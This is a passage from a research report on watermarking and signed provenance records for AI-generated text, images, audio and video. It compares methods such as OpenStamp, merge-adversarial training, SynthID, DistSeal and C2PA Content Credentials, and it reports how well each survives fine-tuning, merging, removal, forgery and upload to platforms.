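| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |
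| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |

Each figure is based on only 100 texts, so differences of a few points are not meaningful, but the overall pattern is clear. Quantization and pruning (setting some weights to zero) do almost no damage to the watermark. Both aim to change the model's output as little as possible, so they preserve the watermark too.

Fine-tuning damages the watermark most. Ordinary text contains far more red tokens than a marked model would write, and training on each one weakens the model's bias toward green tokens. Xue and colleagues confirmed this by showing that a marked model's watermark collapsed after fine-tuning on ordinary text but survived fine-tuning on marked text. Users can remove a watermark this way without knowing it exists. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on, does less damage.

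How much the watermark fades also depends on the subject of the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on mathematics weakened the watermark in news text less than fine-tuning on web pages did, but weakened it much more in mathematical text.

The merging test is harsher than ordinary use. If the developer never publishes the unmarked original, other people can't merge with it. They will mostly merge descendants of the marked release, which all have at least some of the mark.

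More thorough marking helps, but it takes far more training data. In a second experiment, on the smaller GPT-2 model, Gloaguen and colleagues distilled the mark on about nine billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, detection at 1% false positives was 63%, compared with 47% for the shorter distillation. After the same amount of fine-tuning on mathematics, it was 81%, compared with 48%. A model trained on marked text from the start reached 91% on the mathematics test. A developer of a large model would have to plan for this before training starts, and nobody knows whether results from GPT-2 carry over to models thousands of times its size.

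### Training against merging

Scharff and colleagues published a remedy for merging in July 2026. *Merge-adversarial training* is distillation with a simulated merge at every step. It starts with the original model θ₀ and a copy of it, θ, and repeats the following:

1. Take a training text and calculate the original model's next-token probabilities, with the green bias added.
2. Pick a random number α between 0.1 and 1.
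3. Build a temporary merged model, θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀.
4. Measure how far the merged model's probabilities are from the marked ones in step 1.
5. Adjust θ, and only θ, to reduce that distance.

In ordinary distillation, the finished model only has to carry the watermark. Here the watermark must also be detectable after merging, even when the model supplies as little as a tenth of the merged weights. Choosing α at random was essential. In a trial on a one-billion-parameter model, fixing α at 0.3 made the watermark survive less well at every merging ratio tested, including 0.3, and made the text noticeably worse.

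In the main experiment, the Zurich researchers marked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with both methods. They fine-tuned one copy on mathematics and another on German, then merged the two, as a hobbyist might do to get a model that is good at both. After an even merge with SLERP, a popular method that blends weights along an arc instead of a straight line, the share of texts caught at 1% false positives changed as follows:

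| Text | Ordinary distillation | Merge-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 35% | 47% |
| German | 22% | 70% |
| Mathematics | 8% | 53% |

Across the SLERP merges tested, merge-adversarial training raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Before merging, both versions were detected about 98% of the time in English, so the improvement doesn't come from a stronger initial watermark. The method also worked for two other kinds of distilled watermark. Merging in equal parts with the unmarked original model had cut their detection rates from almost 90% to about 7% and 2%, but with merge-adversarial training the rates after merging were 88% and 87%. Detection of GaussMark, for which no such training exists yet, fell from 89% to 34% in the same kind of merge.

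Fine-tuning still weakens the watermark as much as it does with ordinary distillation. Detection in English fell from 98% to 34% after fine-tuning on German, 36% after mathematics and 51% after French, compared with 35%, 35% and 52% for ordinary distillation. Only 17% of German text from the model fine-tuned on German was detected. Merging two of these models raised detection in English to 47%, which is higher than the rate for either model alone but well below the original 98%.

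OpenMark tries to solve both problems. During training, it searches for the weight change that would most weaken the watermark, then trains the model to keep the watermark despite that change. Xue and colleagues report 57% detection after an equal-weight merge, compared with at most 34% for earlier methods, and 70% after 300 steps of fine-tuning, compared with at most 48%. Detection fell to 37% after 1,500 steps. These results allow a 5% false-positive rate, so they are higher than they would be at the 1% rate Scharff and colleagues used.

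Xue and colleagues also offer a platform that puts 16 text-watermark configurations through the same tests of detection, quality and resistance to changes. A joint effort would need common tests in any case, because without them each group picks its own models, thresholds and amounts of fine-tuning, and developers can't tell which method is best.

### How well OpenStamp lasts

OpenStamp has the best detection rates so far on unmodified models. Bakshi and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with 500 texts of 200 tokens each. On Llama, it detected at least 99.9% of watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate. GaussMark and ordinary distillation, tuned to give text of similar quality, detected only 45–55%. OpenStamp also worked with the same settings on four more models from different developers.

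OpenStamp holds up well in a paraphrasing test of robustness, which is a watermark's ability to survive edits to the text. After a second language model reworded each passage while keeping its meaning, OpenStamp detected 91% of the Llama texts and 79% of the Mistral texts, compared with about 60% on both for ordinary distillation. Removing the matrix P, which groups passages by meaning, lowered OpenStamp's rates to 76% and 73%.

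Code remains harder to watermark than prose. With false positives held to 0.1%, OpenStamp detected 92% of Python programs from Llama and 84% from Mistral, while ordinary distillation detected less than a fifth. Even a perfect watermark in code would do little against hacking, because the attacker runs the program and the victim may never see its source code.

The evidence on fine-tuning is more mixed than the headline results suggest. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned the marked models on web text for up to 2,500 steps, or about 60 million tokens. Every mark weakened, though OpenStamp's remained the strongest. But they used only LoRA, which is gentler than the full fine-tuning that did the most damage in the 2025 tests.

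A second test trained the models to follow instructions, as many users do. Afterwards OpenStamp still caught practically all news text, but only 70% of the Llama model's answers to instructions and 45% of the Mistral model's. Such answers are mostly what people want from these models. The test did not fine-tune the output layer, where OpenStamp puts its mark, so a user who trains that layer too might weaken the watermark more.

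An older scheme, which adds a fixed random bonus to each token's logit, did slightly better on the answers, with 71% and 59%. It has little practical use because most open-weight models have no such bonus in their last layer and a user can simply delete it. OpenStamp's change is harder to remove, since no model works without an output layer. When Bakshi and colleagues replaced the output layer with random numbers and retrained it on 800 million tokens, the model's text was still far worse than before. They didn't test starting from the output layer of a related, unmarked model, which might work better for an attacker.

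Marking can also make a model worse for honest users. *Perplexity* measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and lower values usually mean more natural text. OpenStamp raised it by 15–21% on three of the four additional models and by 48% on the smallest. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning didn't change measurably. Merge-adversarial training lowered a score in school mathematics from 85% to 82%. These losses are small, but a developer that competes on such scores may hesitate to accept them if its rivals don't.

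Nearly all the experiments used models with one to eight billion parameters, and the leading open-weight models are far larger. Scharff and colleagues say that moving to larger models is conceptually straightforward, but they haven't tried it.

### Who can run the detector

A platform that wants to check for marks needs a detector, and what a developer can hand over depends on the method.

OpenStamp's detector needs the original output layer U, which must stay secret. The published model contains U + ΔW, so anyone who had U could subtract it to recover ΔW and remove the watermark. GaussMark has the same weakness, since its key is the published weights minus the original ones. The developer must therefore run the detector itself and let others submit texts to check.

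Watermarks built into weights can't protect a model whose original weights are already public, because people can download the unmarked version instead. Bakshi and colleagues have published marked versions of four popular models, but these can only serve as demonstrations, since the originals are still available.

A detector that runs on the developer's servers is inconvenient for others to use. A social network in Europe would have to send its users' posts to a company in Beijing or Seattle and trust the results. Each post would require a full run of the model, which the network would have to pay for or wait for. If the company closed or stopped running the detector, no one could read the watermarks in millions of files.

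Distilled red-green marks avoid most of this. The detector is a hash function and a key that run on any computer, and the developer can give it to any number of platforms. However, each additional holder makes a leak more likely, and someone with the key can rebuild the green lists and edit a text until it passes. For now, ordinary fine-tuning also removes these marks more easily than the ones that are harder to share.

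Keeping the key secret also makes cooperation harder. In the assurance game described earlier, developers adopt a safeguard if they can see that others have done so, which is hard to see without the key. Desyatirikov tried to confirm Anthropic's watermark from outside by analysing which words its models chose. The published test found nothing in ten attempts on a model that Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern, but the model had refused some versions of the prompt much more often than others, which made the result inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance.

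If a developer offers a watermark detector, open weights make it easier to test. Anyone can generate a thousand texts on their own machine, submit them with a thousand human-written ones, and see whether the detector tells them apart. The developer would have to limit how many slightly different versions of one text a person can submit, because, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out, unlimited queries would help an attacker find a version the detector misses.

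### Why many marks mean many false alarms

If every developer uses its own key, a platform has to run a separate detector for each key. The number of models matters less, because variants that users derive from a marked model inherit its key. But even a modest number of developers creates a statistical problem.

Suppose twenty developers mark their models, and each detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts. A human text passes one detector with probability 0.99. If the detectors err independently, it passes all twenty with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm is

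1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

One detector would wrongly flag 10,000 of a million posts by human writers. If twenty detectors made independent errors, at least one of them would wrongly flag about 182,000 of the posts. The total will be lower if the detectors tend to flag the same unusual texts, and it can't exceed 200,000.

The platform can make each detector stricter. To keep the combined false-positive rate at 1%, each detector must wrongly flag only about 0.05% of human texts, which raises the threshold from z = 2.33 to about 3.29. In a 200-token text with γ = 0.25, this raises the minimum from 65 green tokens to 71. A fresh mark is still easy to detect, since the text in the first example has 90 green tokens.

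The stricter threshold used with twenty detectors makes a weakened mark harder to detect. Suppose fine-tuning has weakened a model's mark until its 200-token texts contain 68 green tokens on average. A single detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch about 70% of these texts. As one of twenty under the stricter threshold, it would catch about 35%.

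## Watermarks in images, audio and video, and shared detectors

Some developers now share a watermark for images, audio and video, so platforms need fewer detectors. Google DeepMind's SynthID marks files made with tools from at least four companies, and one detector finds all the marks. Using one detector instead of four leaves only one chance of wrongly flagging an unmarked photograph. But SynthID's image watermark is added after the image is generated, and someone running an open-weight model on their own computer can skip that step.

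### How one network hides a message and another reads it

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and most of them can change slightly without anyone noticing. An image watermark uses this slack to carry a hidden string of bits, the *payload*. Older methods altered the numbers by a fixed formula. Since about 2017, researchers have mostly trained two neural networks instead: an encoder, which hides the bits, and a detector, which reads them. (Engineers often call the second network a decoder, but image generators have a different part of that name.)

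Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google does this. Training repeats five steps:

1. Take an image and choose a payload at random.
2. The encoder makes small changes to the pixels, which depend on both the image and the payload.
3. Separate code edits the marked image at random, for instance by cropping, rotating or compressing it.
4. The detector tries to recover the payload from the edited image.
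5. Training adjusts both networks so that the detector gets more bits right, within a limit on how much the encoder may visibly change.

Without the third step, the encoder could put its signal where the first crop would destroy it.

SynthID handles the question of whether a mark is present separately from the question of what it contains. For the first question, training looks for the encoder f and detector g that minimise

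E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ],  subject to  d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is an image and τ is a random edit. The detector should output +1 for a marked image and −1 for an unmarked one, and the penalty ℓ is high when it gives the wrong answer. The visible difference between the original and the marked image is d, and ε is the largest difference the designers allow.

A larger ε makes the mark easier to detect and lets it carry more bits, but people may see it. Gowal and colleagues relied on human judges to set the limit, because automatic measures of image quality missed flaws that people noticed. *Pixel Seal* (2025), which presents a newer watermark from Meta, reports the same problem. Some pictures, such as flat logos, hide a mark so poorly that Google doesn't mark them.

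As with OpenStamp, no formula turns the detector's score into a false positive rate, so Google compares the score with those of n images that it knows to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

A file that outscores all 9,999 comparison images has p = 0.0001. Flagging only files with p below 0.001 keeps false positives to 0.1% if new files resemble the comparison set. Comparing the file with marked images as well lets the system give no answer when the score is unclear.

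Google tested SynthID-O, the version it offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs using 30 kinds of everyday edit. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.72% of marked images after edits at maximum strength. The next best method, Meta's Watermark Anything, detected 83.37%. In the hardest test, which combined several strong edits, SynthID-O detected 98% and its closest rival 56%. Google ran these tests itself, and they measured resistance to accidental damage more than to deliberate removal.

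Much the same approach works for sound and video. Meta's *Video invisible watermarking at scale* (2025) describes subtle changes to the pixels of an image or the waveform of a recording. According to Rijo's *Explaining SynthID* (2026), SynthID marks a video frame by frame and marks the soundtrack separately. A check can therefore find a mark in ten seconds of the audio and none in the picture, which is useful if someone has added an artificial voice to real footage.

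### Marks outside and inside the generator

Google marks files after generation so that one encoder can serve all its current and future models. A mark built into a particular generator could need a new detector with each version. Marking after generation is a sensible choice for a company that runs its generators on its own servers, but it offers almost no protection for open-weight models. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can get rid of the mark by "removing a single line of code".

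The alternative is to change the generator's weights. In many image generators, the main model produces a *latent*, a compressed grid of numbers that represents the picture, and a smaller network, the image decoder, expands it into pixels. A developer can build the watermark into either network.

*The Stable Signature* (2023), a method from Meta, put the watermark in the image decoder. The developer chooses one bit string for the whole model and starts with a trained watermark detector. The decoder rebuilds training images from their latents, and the detector reads the bits in each result. Training adjusts the decoder until the bits match the chosen string, while keeping each image close to what the original decoder would produce. This took fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one GPU. The model's ordinary output then carried the string, with no separate watermarking step that a user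 could delete. But *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) showed that the mark was easier to remove than Meta had thought, because someone with the weights could train it out and keep the image quality.

Rebuffi and colleagues, most of them also at Meta, published a successor called DistSeal in January 2026. They first train an encoder that marks latents instead of pixels. Then they build its mark into the weights, either by fine-tuning the main model on marked latents so that it learns to produce them itself, or by training the image decoder to turn unmarked latents into marked pictures.

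Marking the latent matters because an image decoder can't easily learn fine pixel patterns. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained a decoder simply to imitate a pixel-level mark, the detector read 51% of the bits correctly, about the same as guessing. With a latent mark, it read 94% correctly. In their diffusion model (a generator that starts from random noise and refines it in steps), the finished method worked about as well as adding the same kind of mark after generation. Averaged over a range of ordinary edits, the detector read 94.8% of the bits correctly when the mark was in the main model and 96.8% when it was in the decoder, compared with 95.2% when it was added afterward.

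### What fine-tuning does to an image mark

A mark in the main model weakens when users fine-tune it. Rebuffi and colleagues tested this by training on just 50 unmarked images with LoRA, the small add-on files that most makers of deepfake variants use. After 2,500 steps at a low learning rate, the detector still read 82% of the bits from the diffusion model and 76% from a second generator, which builds pictures from tokens as a language model builds text. At ten times that learning rate, the figures fell to 70% and 65%.

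These percentages make the watermark look stronger than it is, because guessing gets 50% of the bits right. The payload had 64 bits, of which an unmarked image matches about 32 by chance, with a standard deviation of 4. To keep false positives below 1%, a detector must require at least 42 matches. If it reads each bit correctly with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, it detects about four in five marked images. At 65%, it detects only about half. At the stricter 0.1% false positive rate that Google uses in its tests, the minimum is 45 matches, and the detector finds just over half of marked images at 70% bit accuracy and about a fifth at 65%. These figures are rough because real bits are not independent, but they suggest that an image mark in the main model weakens under fine-tuning much as a text mark does.

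A watermark in the image decoder is unaffected by changes to the main model. LoRAs normally leave the decoder unchanged, so the watermark still works for people who make or download them without thinking about watermarks. But a user can avoid it by replacing the decoder with an unmarked one that fits the same latents. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore recommend marking the main model if an unmarked decoder is already public.

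Whether to put the watermark in the decoder or the main model depends on which users a developer hopes to reach. A watermark in the decoder survives casual fine-tuning but is lost if someone deliberately swaps the decoder, while one in the main model survives that swap but fades with fine-tuning. Both test models were research systems that generate a fixed set of object types, so the results may not hold for the models people use to make deepfakes. Rebuffi and colleagues leave video generators to future work.

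### Meta's free tools and its private one

Other developers can use Meta Seal, a collection of watermarking tools that Meta publishes with open weights under the permissive MIT licence. It includes tools for adding and detecting watermarks in finished images, video, audio and text, and a tool for testing whether outsiders can forge a mark. It also includes Stable Signature and DistSeal, which build watermarking into the generating model itself. This is close to the best-shot case described earlier, although developers still have to fit the tools to their own models.

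Meta instead marks images from its own generator, Muse Image, with Content Seal, which isn't compatible with SynthID. Content Seal is proprietary, although Meta released earlier versions openly, according to Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video*. Engadget's reporter found that Meta's online checker recognised screenshots of new Muse images but not pictures from Meta's earlier models. The reporter also reached a daily limit after a handful of uploads. In July 2026, Reuters found that the checker missed cropped versions of fakes made with Meta's own AI.

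Incompatible systems can also interfere with each other. For example, a developer may publish a model with a mark in its weights, and a host that runs the model may add a second mark to every picture. Rebuffi and colleagues tested such combinations and found that a second mark reduced the share of DistSeal bits read correctly by less than one percentage point in the token-based generator, but by seven to eight points in the diffusion model. The loss was largest, at over 20 points, in pictures that had also been cropped, compressed and brightened or darkened.

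### Who uses SynthID

SynthID began in August 2023 as a trial for some customers of Google's Imagen image generator. Google had marked 10 billion items by May 2025 and over 100 billion images and videos a year later. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that by October 2026 the total was more than 180 billion, along with 240,000 years of audio. Nobody knows how many AI-made files exist, so these figures don't show what share of them carries a mark.

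OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026. Google's public detector also recognises marks from Nvidia, the chip company, and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and Google says Apple will follow "soon". Google named ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices, as another adopter in May, but the detector's front page doesn't list it. Companies can share the watermark because its payload can distinguish one company's files from another's.

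Several of these companies also publish open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma family produce text, so image watermarks don't apply to them. Nvidia, however, publishes the weights of Cosmos, a family of video generators. SynthID uses a separate encoder to mark finished images and video frames, so its mark is not in the weights of Cosmos or any other model. Anyone who runs Cosmos on their own machine gets unmarked video unless another program marks it. The detector's list of four companies does not include Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which make the Stable Diffusion and Flux models in the deepfake study.

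Google could let developers ship its watermark encoder with their open models, but users could delete it. Anyone who kept it could produce marked and unmarked versions of the same picture, which make attacks easier, and could also put the mark on genuine photographs. Gowal and colleagues say that security for open models, where an attacker can inspect everything, still needs work.

### Secret detectors, public detectors and attacks on them

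A company that shares a watermark has to decide who may check for it. If it keeps the detector secret, attackers can't easily find out whether they have removed a mark, but nobody else can check a suspicious picture or test the company's claims. If it publishes the detector's weights, as Meta does with its research models, a newspaper can check files privately and a platform can scan millions of them, but attackers can also test their removal attempts without limit. Gowal and colleagues warn that removal is particularly easy against open models, and that opening one version may make similar private versions vulnerable.

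Google lets the public use its detector, but with limits. For more than a year, only selected journalists and researchers had access. Google made the detector a public website on 7 October 2026, as Kohli announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026). Users upload a file and learn whether the detector found a mark, and where in a recording it lies. They have to sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. Google also sets daily limits, and its terms ban bulk checks by software, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. The limits slow attackers down, but they also prevent a social network from using the site to scan its users' posts, so it has to make its own arrangement with Google.

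Attackers try either to remove the watermark from an AI-generated picture so that it passes as unmarked, or to forge one on a genuine picture, which could help a politician dismiss real evidence as fake. Forgery also makes a shared system more fragile, because a false mark can discredit one of the partners as well as the picture.

Research watermarks have done badly against both removal and forgery. *PGID* (2026) tested several marks that developers build into the generation process. After removal attacks, the usual detectors found almost none of the marks, and they accepted nearly 100% of forgeries. An improved detector recovered almost all the removed marks and gave forged images scores closer to those of unmarked ones. These gains may be temporary, since attackers can adapt to the new detector. SynthID has had less outside testing, but *MarkNull* (2026) checked 20 marked images through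 Google's Gemini app and found that the mark survived a simpler removal attempt but not stronger ones.

A weakness in the detector is easier to fix than one in the encoder. Google can retrain the detector at any time, and the new version also works on files already in circulation. A weakness in the encoder remains in every picture it has marked. Google can also store a compact fingerprint of each file it generates and accept a mark only if the file matches a stored fingerprint. Gowal and colleagues explored this as a defence against forgery. It requires a large database and can't cover pictures that people generate on their own machines.

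Watermarks are still useful despite these weaknesses. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025), which eight countries and the European Commission support, acknowledges that attackers can defeat even the strongest marks, but cites research that finds them reliable against less sophisticated adversaries. Most people who share a fake picture don't care about its watermark and don't know how to remove one. The agenda also calls for better shared tests of how well watermarks resist removal and forgery.

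### What outsiders have to take on trust

The public detector lets anyone check a file, but Google still controls the encoder, the detector, the payloads and the threshold. Outsiders can't calculate the false positive rate, and the website's documents include no accuracy figures, Rijo notes. The 99.72% result comes from Google's tests of the partner version, which may differ from the version on the website. Researchers can test the site with their own files, though the daily limits make it slow to measure a false positive rate of one in a thousand.

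Users also depend on Google to keep old marks readable, since a picture from 2023 may matter in a court case in 2035. Each new encoder adds another version to detect, which takes resources. The companies' other checkers are narrower. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that OpenAI's reads only OpenAI's marks and Gemini reads only Google's.

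The watermark and its detector also raise privacy concerns. The partner version's payload has 136 bits, far more than needed to identify a company and enough to give every user or file its own number. There is no evidence that Google does this, but users can't rule it out because the public site doesn't display the payload. The International Network's agenda raises the general risk that others could use a durable mark to track people without their consent. Checking a sensitive picture also requires signing in and uploading it to Google. Rijo reports that the site deletes uploads once it returns a result but keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours.

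Partners also take a commercial risk. OpenAI competes with Google and now relies on it to recognise OpenAI's files and handle the payloads fairly. An independent body could run the detector instead, with published error rates and a duty to keep old versions working. That would remove some of these worries but give attackers one more organisation to steal from.

### What "no watermark found" means

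According to Google's website, a clean result means that the detector found no confident signal, which doesn't entirely rule out AI. The file may come from a company that doesn't use SynthID, or heavy editing may have damaged the mark. How reassuring a clean result is depends mostly on how many AI-made pictures carry a mark.

In an invented example, 30% of the pictures a newspaper receives are AI-made, 60% of those carry a watermark, and the detector catches 95% of watermarked pictures. Of 1,000 pictures, 300 are AI-made and 180 of those are watermarked. The detector catches 171 and misses the other 129 AI-made pictures. It also finds no watermark in the 700 genuine pictures, apart from perhaps one false alarm. A picture with no detected watermark therefore has a 129 in 829 chance, or about 16%, of being AI-made, which is roughly half the original 30%.

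Now suppose that only 5% of the AI-made pictures are marked, as might be true of pictures that malicious users make with open models. The detector catches about 14 of the 300, and the other 286 come back clean along with the 700 genuine pictures. The probability that a clean picture is AI-made is then about 29%, almost the same as the 30% before the check.

In general, if p is the share of pictures that are AI-made, m the share of those that are marked, and d the share of marked pictures that the detector catches, then

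P(AI-made, given a clean result) = p(1 − dm) / [p(1 − dm) + (1 − p)]

The formula ignores false alarms, which hardly affect a clean result. With p at 30%, it gives these probabilities:

| Share of AI-made pictures that are marked | Detector catches 95% | Detector catches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 29% |
| 60% | 16% | 15% |
| 80% | 9% | 8% |
| 100% | 2% | 0% |

At 60% coverage, a perfect detector would improve the result by only about one percentage point, while raising coverage to 80% would improve it by six. Google's detector is very good at finding marks after ordinary edits, so most of the remaining gain has to come from more developers marking their output. The useful measure is coverage among the pictures people are likely to check. Marking another billion holiday cards made with Gemini would raise overall coverage without helping a newspaper that receives political fakes made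 with open models.

A positive result is much stronger evidence. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector wrongly flags about 0.7 of the 700 genuine pictures. A flagged picture is then more than 99% likely to carry a real mark in the first example and about 95% likely in the second. If people forged marks on just 1% of genuine pictures, those figures would drop to about 96% and 65%, so forgery makes a positive result least reliable where few AI-made pictures are marked. Even a real mark shows only that someone made or edited the picture with AI. A news photograph that an editor has retouched with one of Google's tools may carry the same mark as a picture generated entirely by AI.

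## Signed records of where a file came from

A signed provenance record can list each edit to a picture, while a watermark has room for little more than an identifier. A newspaper can therefore use the record to tell a retouched photograph from a picture that AI made entirely. Anyone can check the signature without a secret key, which avoids the dilemma over who may run a watermark detector. But the record is stored alongside the pixels rather than in them, so it is much easier to lose than a watermark.

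The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the standard drew on two earlier projects, one from Adobe and one from the BBC and Microsoft. C2PA calls its records *Content Credentials*.

### One image from generator to viewer

Black Forest Labs signs the pictures that customers make with Flux on its servers. Black Forest Labs' *C2PA and Content Credentials in FLUX outputs*, updated in August 2026, lists the steps. Suppose a customer asks for a picture of a flooded street:

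1. The model generates the picture.
2. The signing software calculates a *hash* of the pixels, a 256-bit number that comes out completely different if even one pixel changes.
3. It writes a *manifest*, a bundle of statements that includes the hash, the time, the model's name and version, and the fact that AI made the picture.
4. It signs the manifest with a *private key*, a secret number that only the company holds. A matching *public key* can check signatures but can't produce them.
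5. It puts the signed manifest into the file with a *certificate*, in which a recognised authority confirms whose key it is.

The company leaves out the prompt, the customer's account and the internet address.

A newspaper that receives the file can run it through a free checker. The checker recalculates the hash from the pixels, and a mismatch means the picture has changed since the signing. It then uses the public key to test the signature, which fails if someone has altered the statements. Finally, it checks whether the certificate traces back to an authority on C2PA's *trust list*. If it doesn't, the checker reports the signer as untrusted.

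If someone crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a second manifest that describes the crop and links it to the first. Other software may change the picture so that it no longer matches the hash, or drop the record.

### What a valid record proves

A file that passes all three checks comes from the named signer, and nothing covered by the hash has changed since it was signed. The signed statements may still be false. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a manifest can be cryptographically valid while attributing an AI-generated picture to a human. A camera can also sign a genuine photograph of a staged event. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that people should trust the content only as far as they trust the signer.

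Even the narrower guarantee has gaps. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested the specifications and several products, and found ways around most of the protections:

- The standard lets a device leave parts of a file out of the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves out the location, so the researchers could change it, and a checker displayed the false one.
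- Nothing in the signed data refers to the separate timestamp, so they could replace that too.
- Checkers don't have to find out whether an authority has revoked a certificate.
- Certificates expire. A picture from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, includes some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, are more optimistic and think checkers can give high-confidence results if secure servers create, sign and check the file.

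None of these flaws breaks the signature itself. To sign a new picture as Black Forest Labs, an outsider still needs the company's key or access to a machine that will sign with it. Either is easy to get when the software runs on the user's own computer.

### Why a downloadable generator can't keep a key secret

If Black Forest Labs put its private key inside the Flux download so that every copy could sign its own pictures, anyone could extract the key and sign anything in the company's name. They could make a genuine photograph of a crime look AI-made by attaching a Flux record to it, or sign a fake with a record that leaves out the use of AI. Checkers couldn't tell these signatures from the company's own. Revoking the certificate would also invalidate legitimate signatures, and anyone could extract the new key from the next release.

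Hardware solves part of this problem, because many computers have a chip that stores a key and never releases it. But the owner of a PC can modify any program on it, as Young and colleagues explain, and little stops a modified program from using the chip to sign something false, even if the attacker can't see the key. Phones are safer, because Android and iOS can confirm that the signing program is unmodified. This check helps a camera app more than an open generator, which people download partly to modify.

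Sealed devices have also failed. The photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's checker still accepted the signature while another checker rejected it, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

### Who can sign instead

The simplest answer is for the host or application to sign files, since its key never leaves its servers. Black Forest Labs does this for its own services and for partner services where it controls the output. It doesn't let anyone else use its certificates, so people who run Flux themselves have to obtain their own or leave their files unsigned. The hosted version signs its output automatically, while the download page for the open-weight version, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, offers example watermarking code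 and links to the C2PA standard. That page has recorded more than 220,000 downloads in a single month.

A user can also sign under their own name, so that a leaked key harms only them and not every user of the model. ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models at home, had no built-in way to do this. Starling Lab's *Comfy C2PA Signer* (2025) is a free add-on that signs each picture as AI-generated and can record the model, the settings and the author. ComfyUI Wiki's *Provcheck Adds a C2PA Watermark Node for ComfyUI* (2026) describes a newer add-on that works offline, adds an open watermark and can tie the signature to the user's account on the social network Bluesky.

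Checkers will treat a personal signature as untrusted unless its certificate traces back to C2PA's list, and the authorities on that list issue certificates only for products that have passed an evaluation. The signature is still useful to someone who knows the account behind it. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* describes how a named person can sign chosen statements in addition to the tool's own signature.

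These add-ons help artists and researchers who want to disclose their use of AI, but people who make fakes to deceive have no reason to use them. Nearly all text from open-weight language models will also be unsigned, because C2PA covers text only inside files such as PDFs and Office documents.

### How often a record survives an upload

In the most recent independent test, on 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026) asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only one of the two, which left 17 files. The researchers checked each file for C2PA records, other metadata and watermarks, then posted it publicly from a new account with standard settings and looked for an automatic AI label 24 hours later. They posted only the eight videos to YouTube.

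| Platform | All uploads labelled | Uploads with a verifiable C2PA record labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 11 of 11 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 7 of 11 |
| X | 7 of 17 | 7 of 11 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| Total | 36 of 59 (61%) | 28 of 38 (74%) |

A verifiable record seems to help, though not reliably. TikTok says it reads C2PA data, but it missed both of OpenAI's files, which had valid records.

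The researchers then downloaded the posts, where the platforms allowed it, and found that most of the original signals were gone. The exceptions were signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers can read, such as SynthID. A platform may therefore read a record, label the post and delete the record, so the next site where someone reposts the file has no record to read. Only TikTok consistently added a new record of its own label to downloaded files.

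The test used one account and one prompt on one day, so it is too small to rank the platforms. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found worse results earlier. In its first audit, it published 516 AI posts on five platforms, and the platforms labelled about a third. In its second audit, in 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI posts, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105. Instagram's much better score in September may reflect improvement or a different mix of tools. Indicator also found that Meta wasn't adding Content Credentials to its own generator's output, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. In September, the Meta AI image still carried only unsigned metadata.

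All these testers left the records in place, but someone trying to deceive people might remove them. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 public posts by hand. Searches on subjects such as war and elections turned up 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label. Nobody knows how many of the other 29 came from tools that never write a record.

### Finding a lost record

If a file's record is missing, a checker can sometimes recover it from a copy the signer keeps online. The generator hides a short identifier in the pixels as a watermark, and the checker reads the identifier and uses it to look up the copy. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends combining records and watermarks in this way, since a watermark holds less information but lasts longer. Young and colleagues consider this one of only two ways to get a high-confidence result, the other being an intact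 record.

Once a platform recompresses a picture, the hash in its signed record no longer matches, and only the watermark connects the picture to that record. This link is weaker than the hash because an attacker who forges the watermark on another picture gives it someone else's valid history. A checker that displays a thumbnail of the original would expose a crude swap.

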